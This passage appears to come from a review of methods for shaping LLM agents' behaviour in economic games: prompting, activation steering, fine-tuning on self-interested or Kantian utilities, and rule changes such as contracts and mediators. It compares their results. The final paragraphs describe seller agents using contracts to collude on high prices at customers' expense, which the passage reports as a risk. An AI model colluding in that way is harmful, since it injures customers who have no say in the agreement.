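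The main advantage of steering is this kind of fine adjustment. Fan and colleagues showed it most clearly in a gambling task, where agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that ranged from 10 to 180 tokens. Untreated agents switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Calling them "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while calling them "slightly" risk-taking made them gamble for prizes as small as 20 to 25. Boosting two features moved the switching point to between 65 and 75, depending on the strength of the boost. Using the probe, they set the switching point to chosen targets between 30 and 200, with an average error of about two tokens.

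In the ultimatum game, however, prompting could also produce intermediate results. Fan and colleagues put six worked examples with written reasoning in the prompt and varied how many ended with the offer being accepted. This moved the acceptance threshold between about 10 and 40. The examples and the probe covered different ranges, and neither was clearly better.

The probe's direction probably does not represent altruism. Fan and colleagues labeled every acceptance as high altruism, but a purely selfish responder would also accept every offer. The training data came from untreated agents facing different offers, so the probe may just have learned to recognize a good offer. Adding its direction could then make the model treat an offer of 20 as if it were 50. At a threshold of 60, the agent turns down 55 tokens out of 100, which a dislike of getting less than the other player cannot explain.

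The generous direction in the dictator study made responders more demanding, while the altruistic direction here made them less demanding. Users therefore have to test what a direction does in the intended game rather than rely on its label. They also have to test the strength, because too much steering produces nonsense and boosting one feature can activate unrelated ones.

### Training on a utility function

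Fine-tuning, unlike steering, permanently changes a model's weights. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be partly moral, meaning that it also applied Kant's version of the universalization test.

Let V(x, y) be the points an agent expects when it follows strategy x and the other player follows strategy y. The two utilities are then

Self-interested: U(x) = V(x, ŷ)

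Moral: U(x) = (1 − κ) · V(x, ŷ) + κ · V(x, x)

Here ŷ is what the agent expects the other player to do. The weight κ on the moral term was 0.5, so the moral agent gave equal weight to its expected points and to the points it would get if the other player copied its strategy.

All the training examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each agent trained on 400 examples with different payoffs. A program computed the best strategy for each example and generated the reasoning. The calculations assumed that others cooperate at the rates people in an earlier experiment had expected of each other, which were 33% for first movers, 28% for second movers after cooperation and 11% for second movers after defection.

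One example from the paper gives each player 81 points for mutual cooperation and 38 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. Each player is equally likely to move first or second. An agent that cooperates when it moves first but always defects when it moves second can expect 51.2 points, or 62 if the other player uses the same strategy. An agent that cooperates when it moves first and returns cooperation when it moves second can expect 49.7 points, or 81 if the other player does the same. The self-interested agent should exploit a cooperator, because 51.2 is more than 49.7. The moral agent averages the two figures for each strategy, which gives 56.6 and 65.3, so it should return cooperation.

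The Kantian rule doesn't always favor equal treatment. In one variation, players got 45 each if both cooperated, but if only one defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 50, so exploitation is the right choice under the rule. The fine-tuned moral agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this variation, compared with 100% in the other five.

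Lu and colleagues also put each motive into GPT-4o's prompt without fine-tuning. The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game. The standard prompt already included an instruction for agents to maximize their points.

| Decision | Standard prompt | Self-interested, prompted | Self-interested, fine-tuned | Moral, prompted | Moral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
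| Returns cooperation | 98% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal ultimatum offer | 92% | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

A self-interested player should defect in the first row, keep the money in the second and accept in the third. Fine-tuning taught the agent to exploit a first mover who cooperated, which prompting had failed to do. In the trust game, fine-tuning worked about half the time, but the printed prompt for that game is inconsistent about which opening move lets the second player choose.

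In the ultimatum game, fine-tuning did worse than prompting. The fine-tuned self-interested agent always rejected the lowest offer, 15 points, even though a rejection left both players with 10. The moral agent should also have accepted that offer, since rejecting it lowers both parts of its utility, but it did so only 2% of the time.

After training, the self-interested agent also cooperated every time it moved first, even when its own stated expectations implied that defecting would earn more. Lu and colleagues suspect that this unintended habit came from their selection of training examples, many of which had cooperation as the right first move.

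This was also a hard test for prompting because the agents had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room to reason, and the GPT-4o version was from August 2024. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, received only the standard prompt. They almost never returned cooperation or money, and they accepted every ultimatum offer. For a user who wants a self-interested agent, choosing a different model would have worked better than fine-tuning GPT-4o.

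Outside the games, Lu and colleagues had pairs of identical agents set prices as competing sellers. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93.

| Agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt suggesting undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested, fine-tuned | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral, fine-tuned | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Fine-tuning lowered prices under both prompts, and the moral agents charged least. But changing the prompt moved every agent's price by at least 0.20, as much as the largest difference between agents with the same prompt. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't remove the need to test prompts. Each result comes from only three runs.

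In another test, the agents rated their willingness to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The moral agent averaged about 66 out of 100, whether it imagined riding with a family member or a coworker. The self-interested agent averaged 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a coworker, but self-interest gives it no reason to want the car in either case, since it would be a passenger itself. Its training clearly changed these answers, but not in the way its utility function would predict.

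Fine-tuning can also affect behavior unrelated to the training examples. The fine-tuned model's score on a test of resistance to harmful requests rose from 0.22 to 0.84. This improvement was unexpected, and a user can't count on side effects being good.

### Making cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of the games rather than the models. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In one-shot games, the five recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

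The experiment tests whether better rules can get agents with selfish instructions to cooperate. The prompt told every agent to maximize its own points, which means defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the result doesn't show that recent models are selfish by default.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The researchers tried four kinds of rule:

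- With repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, which is enough to make steady cooperation pay.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but each player can see the new partner's record. In a second version, players also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With a mediator, players can delegate their move. A mediator might cooperate if both delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone, so that delegating is safe.
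- With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, and cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other player does.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

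| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models made cooperation rarer in games with no added rule, but nearly universal in games with repetition, mediators or contracts. Changing the game has an advantage over prompting and fine-tuning, which, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, depend on users or developers wanting their agents to cooperate. If a generous agent loses money to selfish ones, its owner has a reason to rewrite the prompt, but a good contract removes that reason.

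Total payoffs can be high even when individual payoffs are unequal. Under contracts, before any switching, the non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 114% on the same scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 56% and GPT-4o 45%. The agents almost never expressed concern about inequality in their written reasoning. Contracts produced cooperation without making the agents care about fairness, and agents with the same selfish instructions would presumably defect again if the contracts were removed.

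### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Precision | Transfer | Inspecting and undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writing and testing text | Any model | Coarse with one adjective, finer with examples | Good for clear motives, weaker for vague ones | Read the text or delete it |
| Steering | Hundreds of examples for a probe, far more data for an autoencoder | Internal activations | Fine, but weaker at the extremes | One vector shifted play in several games | Easy to switch off, hard to interpret |
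| Fine-tuning | Training examples and a training run | The weights or a developer's tuning service | Uneven, even in the training game | Partial, with some errors | Readable examples but unreadable weights; undone by returning to the original model |
| Changing the game | Designing and enforcing rules | Control of the rules or the players' agreement | Depends on the rule and the models | Applies only where the rule does | Readable rules, but one player usually can't remove them |

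Prompting is the sensible place to start because it works with any model and mistakes are easy to fix. When the user wants a clear motive and the model follows instructions well, the other methods may add nothing. Prompting can also work better than steering. In a creativity task that Fan and colleagues ran on Llama, asking for reasoning first raised ratings by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, while boosting creativity features lowered them by 0.2.

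Steering is more useful to a researcher who has an open model and needs many small steps between selfish and generous behavior. Most users of commercial models can't access the activations. Even with an open model, a user can't read a vector built from 655 features and argue about what "fair" means in it, as they can with a prompt.

Fine-tuning makes the most sense when an agent will face the same kind of decision many times and prompting has failed. The user should test the fine-tuned agent on every other kind of decision it will make, since the self-interested GPT-4o agent learned to exploit cooperators in one game but turned down free points in another.

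Prompting is weakest when the problem is the other player's behavior, because a user can tell their own agent to be fair but can't write the other agent's prompt. A fair agent that faces a committed defector can only lose or defect as well. A marketplace that offers enforceable contracts can change both agents' incentives at once.

However, rules that help players cooperate can also help them cooperate against everyone else. Two sellers who sign a contract to keep prices high solve their dilemma at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion. The game's payoffs don't protect the customers, because they aren't players. An instruction to consider them might, but the sellers have no reason to write one.
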